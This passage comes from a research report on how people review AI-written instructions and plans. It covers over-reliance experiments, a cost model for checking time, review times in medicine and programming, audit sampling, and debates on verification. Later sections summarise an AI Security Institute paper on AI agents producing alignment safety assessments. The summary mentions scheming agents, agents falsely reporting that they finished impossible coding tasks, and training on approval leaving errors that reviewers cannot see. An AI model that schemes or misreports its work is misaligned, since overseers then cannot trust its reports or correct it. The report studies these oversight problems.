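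People's opinions of the prompts were a poor guide to how well the prompts worked. Participants rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either one alone, but the combination didn't measurably reduce over-reliance. An earlier paper, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), compared two simple kinds of AI explanation with three ways of forcing people to think. According to Ghosh and colleagues, forced thinking reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people often found the most effective versions frustrating.

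In the 2026 experiment, all participants read and rated the output before seeing a prompt, so the experiment doesn't test whether writing an expectation first works better. Researchers could easily add a fifth group that writes down the main steps of a good plan before seeing the AI's plan. The experiment also used plans written by GPT-4o, now an old model, and the planted errors were in writing tasks where mistakes couldn't harm anyone.

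### What people learn by carrying out a plan

Reviewers who only read a plan have to imagine how it will turn out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, measured how much this matters for research ideas. In an earlier study, experts rated ideas for research on language models and preferred those written by an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to those written by human researchers.

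For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea, chosen at random within topics they knew. Nineteen ideas came from people and 24 from the AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote a short paper about the results. They could change details such as the choice of data, but not the proposed method. A panel of 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 10.

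| Rating | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell by one to two points on every rating, significantly more than scores for the human ideas did. The two panels of reviewers overlapped only partly, but the later panel can't simply have been harsher, because the human ideas kept almost the same scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness.

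After the work, the human ideas scored higher than the AI ideas on all four ratings. This reversal is less certain than the fall, because none of the differences is statistically significant if each idea counts once. Most are significant if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but several reviews of the same project aren't independent evidence.

Before anyone had tried the ideas, reviewers often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict" and that the paper would be worth accepting if the experiments succeeded. After the experiments, reviewers could see that some methods hardly beat a simple alternative. They also noticed weaknesses that were already in the proposals, such as missing comparisons with earlier methods or heavy computing requirements. An expert could in principle have spotted some of these by reading the proposal, but a concrete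 result seems to have made them easier to notice.

Carrying out the ideas also showed that some weren't practical. The AI often proposed recruiting native speakers or experts to judge large numbers of answers, and this had made at least one idea more exciting to its first reviewers. The researchers replaced human judges with automatic scoring in six AI projects and no human ones, to save time and money. Leaving out those six projects didn't change the main result.

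A weak research idea also differs from a harmful instruction, because many good research ideas fail and the people who tried these lost only time. The study covered only ideas about prompting language models, and the AI system it used is now old. Still, it shows that experts in a field can overrate AI-written plans when they judge them only by reading. The AI ideas with higher excitement ratings beforehand even tended to get lower ones afterwards. For instructions, a walk-through or small test may correct some of this optimism without anyone having to carry them out in full.

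### When a checklist becomes a ritual

A common objection to a procedure like this is that people will soon fill in the form without doing the work. The chemotherapy nurses, for example, often skipped the armband check on their old form. A busy reviewer could also write "sources checked" without opening any of them.

Organizations can fall into the same habit. According to the NRC's *Task HF4 Procedures Inspection Procedure Upgraded Emergency Operating Procedures*, NRC staff prepared criteria in 1986 for inspecting how well plants kept their commitments on developing emergency procedures. In early 1988 they suspended that program and concentrated on whether the procedures were technically adequate and usable. When the NRC published the results of inspections at 29 plants in 1989, the problems it listed included writer's guides that plants had written after the procedures. Such a plant would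 have the right document on file, but nobody could have used it to write those procedures.

NRC's *Part 52, Emergency Operating Procedures*, a later inspection procedure, still has inspectors look at management controls, but it lists technical adequacy and usability as separate objectives. Someone auditing reviews of AI-written instructions could likewise review a few released instructions again from the beginning.

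It also helps to ask for entries that are hard to write without doing the work. A reviewer can write "Altitude checked" without checking anything, but "Cook lives at 5,280 feet, so 13 pounds, Penn State table" requires asking the cook and finding the table. For the walk-through, the reviewer could record the user's name and first question, since a form full of walk-throughs in which nobody had a question would be suspicious.

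These requirements are weaker than they used to be, because a chatbot can now fill in a detailed and convincing form in seconds. Planted errors are harder to get around, since an organization can see directly whether the reviewer found them. Keeping the list of marked steps short probably also helps, because reviewers have more reason to cheat if they must find a source for every line of a recipe, even trivial steps like washing the beans.

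There is some evidence that people don't always do the minimum. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, participants with the assumptions prompt had to examine only one step of each plan but examined several on average. However, the session lasted only about an hour and participants knew that good feedback could earn a bonus, so a reviewer who sees the same prompt every day for a year may behave differently.

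### When a test would be too late or too dangerous

The other main objection is that reviewers can't test the instructions that most need testing. A week's trial won't reveal that a drug damages the liver over several years, and testing a step that deletes the only copy of a file would delete the file.

Sometimes people can rehearse a dangerous situation without creating it. *Experiences in Systematic Approach to Procedures Validation in Simulator* (Moyano de las Heras, Arroyo Zapata and Hervás Martín, 2021) describes an independent review of emergency procedures at the Krško nuclear plant in Slovenia, which had to include newly installed safety systems. The engineers used a simulator to validate the procedures.

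A simulator can show that a crew finds the right controls in time. It is less useful for showing that the action is right, because the simulated plant behaves as the simulator's designers expect the real one to. If those designers and the people who wrote the procedure share a mistaken belief about the reactor, the test will succeed anyway.

Testers can also measure something that changes before the harm appears. For example, canning laboratories measure the heat inside the jar, which works well because scientists know how much heat kills botulism spores. A normal blood test after a week on a new combination of drugs is much weaker evidence of safety.

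A team can make other steps reversible. For example, it can back up the customer records and confirm that the backup works before letting an agent delete the old database. Starting with a few users also limits the damage, but it usually reveals only common problems. If an instruction harms one user in 100, a trial with 20 people will show no harm about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

If none of this is possible, the reviewer has to rely on the earlier steps and should record that nobody tested the instruction. The reviewer then has to decide whether the sources are strong enough to release it anyway. Laboratories have already tested a safe recipe for canned green beans, so there is little reason to risk a chatbot's new one.

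## How much time checking takes

An eight-step review of a recipe can take longer than writing the recipe. A nurse with 40 discharge sheets to release by noon can't review every sheet that thoroughly, so she has to decide how many minutes to spend on each.

Review time alone is a poor guide, because skipping the review saves the most time. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026), an independent researcher, imagines two analysts who each receive an AI draft of a one-page financial brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against the companies' filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six. The second analyst hasn't saved the extra 28 minutes, because somebody else will have to deal with the two wrong figures. Lijo therefore adds the reviewer's minutes to the minutes that other people later lose to errors,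 and works out how much checking makes the total smallest.

### When another minute is worth it

Suppose a draft contains an error with probability q, and a reviewer needs k minutes on average to find an error that is there. The chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/k)

If k is five minutes, the reviewer finds 63% of errors in the first five minutes, 86% within ten and 95% within 15. Repairing an error found in review takes R minutes, and a missed error takes up c minutes later, so each catch saves c − R minutes.

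The first minute of checking has roughly a q/k chance of finding an error. It therefore saves more than it costs only if q is above

q0 = k/(c − R)

Later minutes find less, because the reviewer has probably caught the error already if there was one. The best moment to stop comes when one more minute of checking would save only one minute later:

V = k ln(q/q0)

In Lijo's example, k is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so an error that gets through wastes ten hours. Checking then saves time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. The table shows the formula's results for several error rates.

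| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Share of errors found | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 72% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

The last column shows, surprisingly, that errors in the released work don't fall as the AI system improves, because the reviewer sensibly checks less. They fall only once the system is good enough that nobody should check its work at all.

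Checking time should rise with the stakes, but less than proportionally. If an escaped error did 100 times as much harm, the best checking time for a draft with a 10% chance of error would rise from 12 minutes to about 35. Making errors easier to find reduces both the checking time and the share of errors that escape. If k fell from five minutes to one, perhaps because every dose had its source printed beside it, the best checking time would fall from 12 minutes to about four, and the escape rate would fall to 0.17%.

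### What the formula leaves out

Lijo assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs don't introduce new errors, and that the reviewer never raises a false alarm. Lijo also assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate and the costs, decides in advance how long to check, and keeps reading for that long even after finding an error.

The last assumption makes little difference. If the reviewer stops at the first error found, the escape rate is no longer constant, falling from 0.84% when 2% of drafts are wrong to 0.60% when 30% are.

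How the chance of finding an error changes during checking matters more. Under the formula, an error that has survived 20 minutes of checking is no harder to find than it was at the start. But a reviewer may spot the obvious errors at once and then struggle to find the rest, or may need ten minutes to understand the case before finding anything. When Lijo tried search curves of both kinds, the best checking time no longer followed the formula, and the escape rate changed with the error rate. A reviewer can also finish searching a short text, for example by comparing every figure in a brief with its source.

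The harm from an escaped error is hard to express in minutes when the error could put someone in intensive care. But a clinic can start with the time it allows for checking and use the formula to work out how much harm that implies. With k and R as above, a clinic that allows five minutes per sheet when one sheet in ten is wrong is acting as if a wrong sheet did less harm than the loss of two and a half hours of somebody's time. The staff can then decide whether they agree with that estimate.

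### Errors that more time won't find

In Lijo's model, a patient enough reviewer finds any error. The following extension, which is this report's own and not Lijo's, drops that assumption.

Suppose the reviewer can recognise only a share a of the errors and would read past the others forever. The chance of finding an error within V minutes is then a(1 − e^(−V/k)). Only recognisable errors repay the time spent looking, so aq takes the place of q in the formula for the best checking time:

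V = k ln(aq/q0)

escape rate = q(1 − a) + q0

Both lines hold while aq is above q0. Below that, checking doesn't pay and the escape rate is simply q.

With Lijo's costs, a 10% error rate and a reviewer who can recognise half the errors, the best checking time falls to 8.9 minutes. About 5.8% of outputs still contain an error after that check. Doubling the time reduces this share only to 5.1%, and no amount of time reduces it below 5%. A reviewer who can recognise every error would reduce it to 3.7% in five minutes.

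The extension also changes the conclusion about better AI systems, which now produce cleaner work because they make fewer of the errors that the reviewer can't see. If the error rate falls from 10% to 4% and the reviewer still recognises half the errors, the escape rate falls from 5.8% to 2.8%. The benefit shrinks if the reviewer can't see most of the remaining errors, as may happen after training on human approval.

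In practice, a reviewer's knowledge has no such sharp boundary. A reviewer who spends ten minutes phoning the surgeon or reading the manual may learn to recognise an error they would otherwise have missed. In the extension, that time raises *a*, while ten more minutes of rereading doesn't.

### What too much trust costs

The best checking time depends on the error rate, but reviewers can only act on their estimate of it. Suppose 10% of drafts are wrong but the reviewer believes 1% are. Using Lijo's figures, the reviewer checks each draft for less than a minute instead of 12, and 8.5% of outputs contain an error instead of 0.85%. This appears to save about 12 minutes per draft, but once the missed errors are counted, the reviewer loses 33.5 minutes per draft overall.

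If the reviewer underestimates the error rate by a factor m but still does some checking, the total loss is

k(m − 1 − ln m)

A reviewer loses much more by trusting drafts too much than by trusting them too little. One who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about seven minutes per draft, so a reviewer who is unsure of the rate should guess high.

Lijo tested the effect of over-trust on AI reviewers. One Claude model drafted briefs with nine figures about three companies, and another reviewed them. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups were enough to check every figure. In its prompt, each lookup counted as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours.

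Lijo planted a wrong figure in 12 of 40 drafts (30%). When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer made at least one lookup in every review, and no wrong figure got through. When the prompt gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in nine of those 12 briefs, or 22.5% of all 40.

The false error rate made the reviewer check less often, but the reviewer still corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed the error. In a third version, the prompt also included an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. This didn't help much. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

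The formula predicts that checking will increase gradually with the error rate, but in a separate set of 120 reviews, the reviewer nearly always made either no lookups or all nine. It switched near the point where a full check became worthwhile, at an error rate of 4.5%. The experiment used a single reviewer model with the costs written into its prompt, so it is weak evidence of how a tired pharmacist would behave.

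Lijo reanalyses an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave business consultants a task they had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the answer right. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60.0% got it right. By Lijo's calculation, using GPT-4 saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have checked little because a wrong answer in an experiment does no harm. The published data can't separate these two explanations.

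People can also become less accurate without becoming faster. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* reports a trial in which pharmacists did a mock medication check. They decided most slowly with an AI tool that didn't show how certain it was, and bad advice from that tool made them less accurate.

### How many clean audits it takes to stop

A reviewer should stop checking once the error rate is below q0, but can only learn the error rate by checking drafts. If n drafts in a row are clean, the highest error rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. Ruling out an error rate above q0 therefore takes about 3/q0 clean drafts in a row.

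| Error rate to rule out | Clean audits needed in a row |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.85% | 352 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

At 12 minutes each, 352 audits take about 70 hours. If reviewers find a single error, the number of audits needed rises to about 560. The audits also have to cover the same kind of task, so 352 error-free discharge sheets for hip operations provide little evidence about sheets for heart failure. Reviewers presumably have to start again with each new version of the AI system.

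When the stakes are low enough, the number of briefs to check is manageable. In Lijo's experiment, the drafting model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, which puts its error rate below about 2.1%. At low stakes, a full check was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%. About 67 clean briefs would have been enough to rule that out, so the review could have stopped.

All of this assumes that the auditors find every error. If they recognise only half, 352 clean audits show only that the error rate is below about 1.7%, and it takes about 700 to show that it is below 0.85%. If they can't recognise a certain kind of error at all, no number of clean audits will rule it out.

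### Review times in medicine

Few studies measure k or c, but some record how long people spend on AI drafts. They mostly find small savings or none.

In one New York health system, an AI tool drafted replies to patients' messages for 75 health professionals from October 2023 to August 2024. The professionals used 19.4% of the drafts, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), an analysis of the system's audit logs. The tool also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that never got a reply. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* gives median response times of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 seconds from scratch. Saving 24 seconds on a fifth of the drafts averages less than five seconds per draft shown, and reading the unused drafts could easily take up that time. Staff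 also chose when to use a draft, and may have used them for easier messages.

An earlier study of 122 physicians, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, found that AI drafts came with longer reading times and no change in the time spent replying.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a much larger study, of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors. The researchers compared AI drafts with what clinicians wrote. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux was worried about constant nausea. The AI suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, while the doctor asked whether she could be pregnant.

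The Dartmouth researchers say editing a draft may take physicians longer than writing the reply themselves. They inferred this from the differences between the texts and left measuring editing time to future work. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that drafts help substantially only if the doctor has to edit less than 30% of the content. He also says physicians he works with report saving about a quarter of their time on shorter messages.

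*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital that timed 17 physicians as they wrote discharge summaries and referral letters for six invented patients, either from scratch or by correcting an AI draft. Correcting a draft saved about 59 seconds on a discharge summary, which took roughly seven and a half minutes from scratch, but added about 53 seconds to a referral letter, which took under three minutes from scratch. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the pattern makes sense, because a reviewer has to read the draft and compare it with the record in any case, and a short letter leaves little writing time to save.

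The corrected drafts were better than the physicians' own documents in most respects. Unreviewed drafts were the fastest to produce but were the worst in quality. The AI model was small and is now old, so a current one might produce drafts that need less correction.

Reviewing an AI draft instead of writing the text can save more time when the text is longer. In *Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials*, clinicians took 18.5 minutes on average to rewrite an information text about jaw-joint disorders and 5.1 minutes to review an AI version. The reviewed texts were as accurate as the ones clinicians wrote alone. These texts are similar to instructions, but they address patients in general, so the reviewer didn't have to check them against an individual patient's record.

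*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* found no significant difference in editing time between emergency department notes written with AI and those written without it. Among 164 clinicians who wrote notes both ways, the median was 19.2 minutes with AI and 18.4 without.

A short editing time may mean that the draft was good or that nobody read it closely. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians left 14.9% of 960 AI-drafted notes unedited. The share of words they changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. Differences between their patients may explain part of that range, but some physicians were probably checking far more than others.

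Better tools can make the check itself faster. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which two junior pharmacists reviewed 213 prescriptions with and without an AI system that flagged possible problems and quoted the relevant part of the drug's package insert. With the system, the average review time fell from 2.33 minutes to 1.12, and the share of faulty prescriptions they missed fell from 45% to 2%. In the formula, the flags probably lowered *k*, and the quotations may also have raised *a* by supplying knowledge that junior pharmacists lacked. The sample contained no dangerous drug interactions, so the study can't show whether the system would catch those.

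### Review times in programming

Many programmers spend a large part of their week reviewing code. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. The median developer reported six to ten hours of review a week. Of those surveyed, 47% said it had become more common since AI-assisted coding arrived for them to review less thoroughly than they wanted to, while 19% said it had become less common. Pressure to review faster was more frequent than before for 42% and less frequent for 13%.

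Most respondents thought that AI tools had made their own reviews faster and better. But those who used AI for review had no less trouble keeping up with the volume than those who didn't. Newman and colleagues suggest that a heavy review load may lead people to adopt the tools. The figures are self-reported, and only about 9% of the developers invited took part.

How often people skip review altogether is less clear. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) looked only at accepted changes and found that the share of agent-written changes that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for changes written by people.

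Often the only person who examines an AI agent's work is the developer who asked for it. Independent review looks more common for agents' work than for people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less common if they count as the author. Anyone who measures review of AI-written instructions will face the same choice, since the doctor who requests a discharge sheet is often the one who approves it.

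Reviewers also seem to spend their time differently on AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 respondents ranked eight review activities by how much time they took, with 1 for the most. Running the code or trying it out ranked higher for AI-written changes (4.91 on average) than for human-written ones (5.98). A programmer can run a change in seconds on a spare copy of the project, but a nurse has no quick way to test a discharge sheet.

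### Spending limited minutes

When there isn't enough time to check everything properly, dividing it equally among the instructions is rarely the best use of it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reviewer has ten discharge sheets, each with a 10% chance of an error, and that k and R are 5 and 10 minutes, as before. A missed error would mean a loss of 6,000 minutes on each of the two sheets about blood thinners and 100 minutes on each of the eight sheets about minor wounds.

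| How the reviewer spends 71 minutes | Minutes per blood-thinner sheet | Minutes per wound sheet | Expected errors that escape | Expected cost of those errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 7 | 7 | 0.24 | 307 minutes |
| By stakes, using the formula | 24 | 3 | 0.45 | 54 minutes |

Prioritizing review by stakes lets nearly twice as many errors through but reduces the harm they cause by more than 80%. A hospital that judged its reviewers only by how many errors get through would encourage them to use the plan that does more harm.

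The reviewer first has to sort the sheets correctly, which also takes knowledge. A reviewer who knows nothing about botulism would put a recipe for canning beans with the harmless ones.

Meta sorts its software changes this way. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts how likely each change is to cause an incident. Changes with a low enough score can go live without human review if they also pass automatic checks and an AI review. For one class of automated sources, the source must also have gone 60 days without causing an incident. The system reviewed more than 535,000 changes and released more than 331,000. The changes it released caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and developers reversed them a third as often.

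Those comparisons don't show that skipping human review is safe in general, because the system selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble. Meta also had its own past incidents to train the risk score on, and it can undo a bad change. Few hospitals have comparable records of which discharge sheets went wrong, and nobody can undo a dose that a patient has already taken.

Reviewers can instead check the outputs for which the AI system reports the lowest confidence. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested this on financial documents, aiming to leave errors in no more than 1% of the items. Without a stated confidence, a person had to check every item. When the system cited its sources and stated its confidence, a person had to check 49% of them, and errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 setups. But on summaries of real filings, the stated confidence barely helped distinguish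 correct outputs from incorrect ones.

Random spot checks can catch instructions that sound confident but are wrong. If a quarter of a system's instructions are bad, a random sample of 17 has a 99% chance of including at least one bad one. But a small sample usually misses rare faults, and it doesn't protect patients whose instruction sheets weren't sampled.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. A person checks every output whose confidence is below a threshold, plus a small random share of the rest. If a spot check finds an error among the confident outputs, the threshold rises sharply, because there are probably many others that nobody checked. Each error found below the threshold lowers the threshold slightly. Over time, this keeps the share of errors that nobody checks close to a chosen target, even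 if the confidence scores are poor.

The guarantee is weak when errors are rare. With spot checks on 5% of the confident outputs and a step size of 0.1 for moving the threshold, the expected share is within 30/n of the target, where n is the expected number of errors so far. This margin is ten percentage points when n is 300, but 100 percentage points when n is 30, so any share would satisfy the guarantee.

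Gibbs and colleagues also assume that the auditor corrects every error in the outputs they check. If the auditor recognises only half the errors, the method can control only that half. With a target of 10%, a tenth of the recognisable errors and all of the others remain, so 55% of the errors reach the people who follow the instructions.

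## Instructions that no available expert can evaluate

If a reviewer can't judge an instruction, somebody else usually can. A surgeon knows when a patient may lift weights, and staff at a canning laboratory know how long to process jars of beans. But AI systems may write plans that no expert knows enough to judge.

Suppose an AI system proposes a way to keep green beans at room temperature without a pressure canner, using plant compounds that nobody has studied. No food scientist could tell from the text whether the beans would be safe. But a laboratory could add botulism spores to some jars, follow the recipe and test the jars for toxin over the following months. That test is an oracle for the recipe even if nobody understands the chemistry. Suppose instead that the system proposes a 30-year plan for a country's food supply, based on equally unfamiliar reasoning. Nobody can test the plan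 in advance, so reviewers have only the text and the arguments for it.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to be catastrophic, argues that people can't check the plans that would matter most, which are those from an AI smarter than people and powerful enough to protect the world from other dangerous AI. Such an AI considers options people wouldn't think of, and its plan takes effect in a world they only partly understand. If the plan achieves something they couldn't achieve alone, it must depend on something they don't know, at least that these actions lead to that result. So they can't work out everything the plan would do from their own knowledge. If they could, the AI would be weaker than they are in that field.

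Yudkowsky also imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They couldn't tell from it why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physics they don't know. They could check whether a working machine cools a room by feeling the air from it, but that test wouldn't show whether the refrigerant damages the ozone layer.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that Yudkowsky's claim was probably wrong and certainly too confident. In Christiano's experience of research and development, checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. People can recognise a good computer science paper they couldn't have written. They can also judge software if they can use it, ask its author for explanations and have the author write good tests. Christiano thinks even philosophy papers are easier to evaluate than to write,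 but admits that the evidence there is less objective.

The most convincing examples come with a reliable way to test the result. Physicists can compare a theory with measurements, and engineers can run programs on a new chip. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* adds sudoku puzzles, which take a long time to solve but are trivial to check. It also adds a website like Instagram, which takes a team years to write. Anyone can quickly try out the website, but that won't show whether it is secure.

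John Wentworth, who also works on AI safety, thinks the intuition that checking is easier than solving comes from a biased set of examples. People who study the mathematics of hard problems often share it, but they mostly think about NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Wentworth's counterexample is a computer program that must eventually stop. Writing one is easy, since a program can print one word and finish. But no method can decide for every possible program whether it will stop. Running a program settles the question only if it stops, because a program that is still running after a year might stop later.

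Christiano answered that a reviewer doesn't have to be able to check every possible program. The reviewer can ask for one that obviously stops and reject any other. Similarly, a reviewer would need precise instruments to confirm that a pile of sand 6.0000001 inches tall is over six inches, but can just ask for a taller pile.

This is a sensible rule for instructions. A reviewer can reject the recipe with the unstudied compounds and ask for one that follows USDA guidance. But following the rule also means rejecting every good plan that reviewers can't follow, and Yudkowsky argues that these include the most valuable plans. The two positions are therefore closer than they look, since much of the disagreement is about how much an AI system could achieve with plans that people can still check.

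Wentworth also argued that reviewing papers seems easy because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing one carried the death penalty. Christiano replied that the same would be true of writing papers. More usefully, Christiano pointed out that a security hole in software may be very hard to find but is usually easy to confirm once somebody has identified it, and that AI systems could identify such holes.

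Even in mathematics, experts can miss an error that they are able to confirm once someone finds it. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood showed that it was flawed. A reviewer who has to release a plan this week can't wait years for someone else to find a flaw in it.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth later guessed that Christiano really believes checking is generally easy, not just easier than producing the work. The difference matters to anyone who has to check a plan. If a plan takes 1,000 years of expert work to produce and 100 to check, checking is ten times easier, but a hospital or a small company still couldn't do it.

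### A safety assessment written by AI agents

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a case where a test could come too late. The case is a plan to have AI agents take over research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The paper comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI.

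Under this plan, each generation of agents works with human researchers to study the next generation. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agents aren't scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is high enough, the developer releases the new agents, which then help to assess the generation after them. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are honest and don't sabotage it, but argue that the assessment could still be convincing and wrong.

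Their argument rests on the difference between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, while a fuzzy task doesn't. Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to judge, since most people can tell whether a photograph shows a bus even if they can't define what a bus looks like. The dangerous tasks are the hard-to-supervise fuzzy ones, on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

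One such task is deciding what an experiment shows. Researchers can't safely put a possibly dangerous AI system in charge of something important to see what it does. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much the results reveal about the real system. Another such task is combining many studies into one estimate when their uncertainties are correlated.

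People have often judged such questions badly. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance that supposedly carried light waves, although they had no evidence for it. Later experiments and theory corrected this error. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on this kind of correction, because developers who trust an over-optimistic assessment may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

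Human researchers also make undetected errors, but the paper gives five reasons why errors in AI-written research may be harder to spot:

- Developers train agents on human approval, which tends to leave the errors that reviewers don't notice.
- Agents make mistakes that people rarely make, so reviewers may not look for them. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it.
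- Agents share training data, training methods and even the same learned parameters, so many of them may make the same mistake.
- Agents can produce far more research than people can, which leaves more room for hidden connections between studies.
- A solution for very capable AI may depend on arguments that no human can follow.

The first three reasons fit what experiments have found in other tasks, such as the finding that the nine AI judges gave about as much information as two independent ones. The fifth is a prediction. Unfamiliar mistakes can also be easier to spot than familiar ones, and a file name containing the word "scheming" would stand out to anyone who thought to look at it.

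Bowkis and colleagues write only that reviewed AI research "could" contain more errors than equivalent human research. They argue from examples and don't measure how many undetected errors AI-written and human-written alignment research contain. One example is that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. Researchers could count those false reports because they knew the tasks were impossible. They have no known answer to check a safety assessment against.

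### How sound studies can add up to a wrong assessment

An assessment can be badly wrong even if every study in it is sound, because the studies may share a mistaken assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new agent isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how such agents behave.

Suppose the chance that the agent is scheming is 50% before anyone studies it. Each paper would wrongly clear a scheming agent 10% of the time, states this openly, and always clears a sound agent. If the papers' mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten would clear a scheming agent is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. But if each paper goes wrong only when the shared theory is false, and the theory has a 10% chance of being false, all ten go wrong together. After ten papers that clear the agent, the chance that it is scheming is then

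(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%

That is the same risk as after one paper, so the other nine have added nothing. A reviewer who checked each paper separately would find no mistake, because each one states its own uncertainty correctly.

The same thing can happen with ordinary instructions. A cardiologist, a pharmacist and a dietitian might each approve their part of a treatment plan while relying on the same wrong kidney test result. Someone could find the problem by asking each of them where they got that result. Connections between research papers are harder to trace, because a group of papers can depend on each other in ways that comparing any two of them doesn't reveal. An agent could pick a few key papers for reviewers to examine closely, but the reviewers would have to trust its choice.

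### Splitting the task and asking a critic

One proposal for helping reviewers is to split a task into parts small enough for a person to judge. Beth Barnes described a version of this on the podcast AXRP (2021). A person trains a model to imitate how they do small tasks, then solves a larger problem by giving parts of it to that model. A second model learns to imitate the person and the first model working as a team. Each repetition produces a model that imitates a larger team, in which every member does only a small task.

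Splitting works well for questions such as whether step 3 of a plan deletes a file that step 5 needs, but less well for safety assessments. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some parts will still be fuzzy, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another. Splitting helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider how often this happens an open question. Somebody must also recombine the answers, and existing methods don't handle connected uncertainties like those of the ten papers.

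An AI critic can also help by pointing out possible errors. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the researcher Jan Leike argues that people are bad at finding all the bugs in a large program, but if a model points to a possible bug, they can decide much more easily whether it is real. Christiano made the same point about security holes. In studies from 2022 and 2024, critics helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but they also invented problems.

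Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when a critic is useful. A strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the strong model. Judges were scored from 0 to 100, with equal weight given to recognising right and wrong solutions. Because the judges were AI models, the results may not apply to people.

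| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
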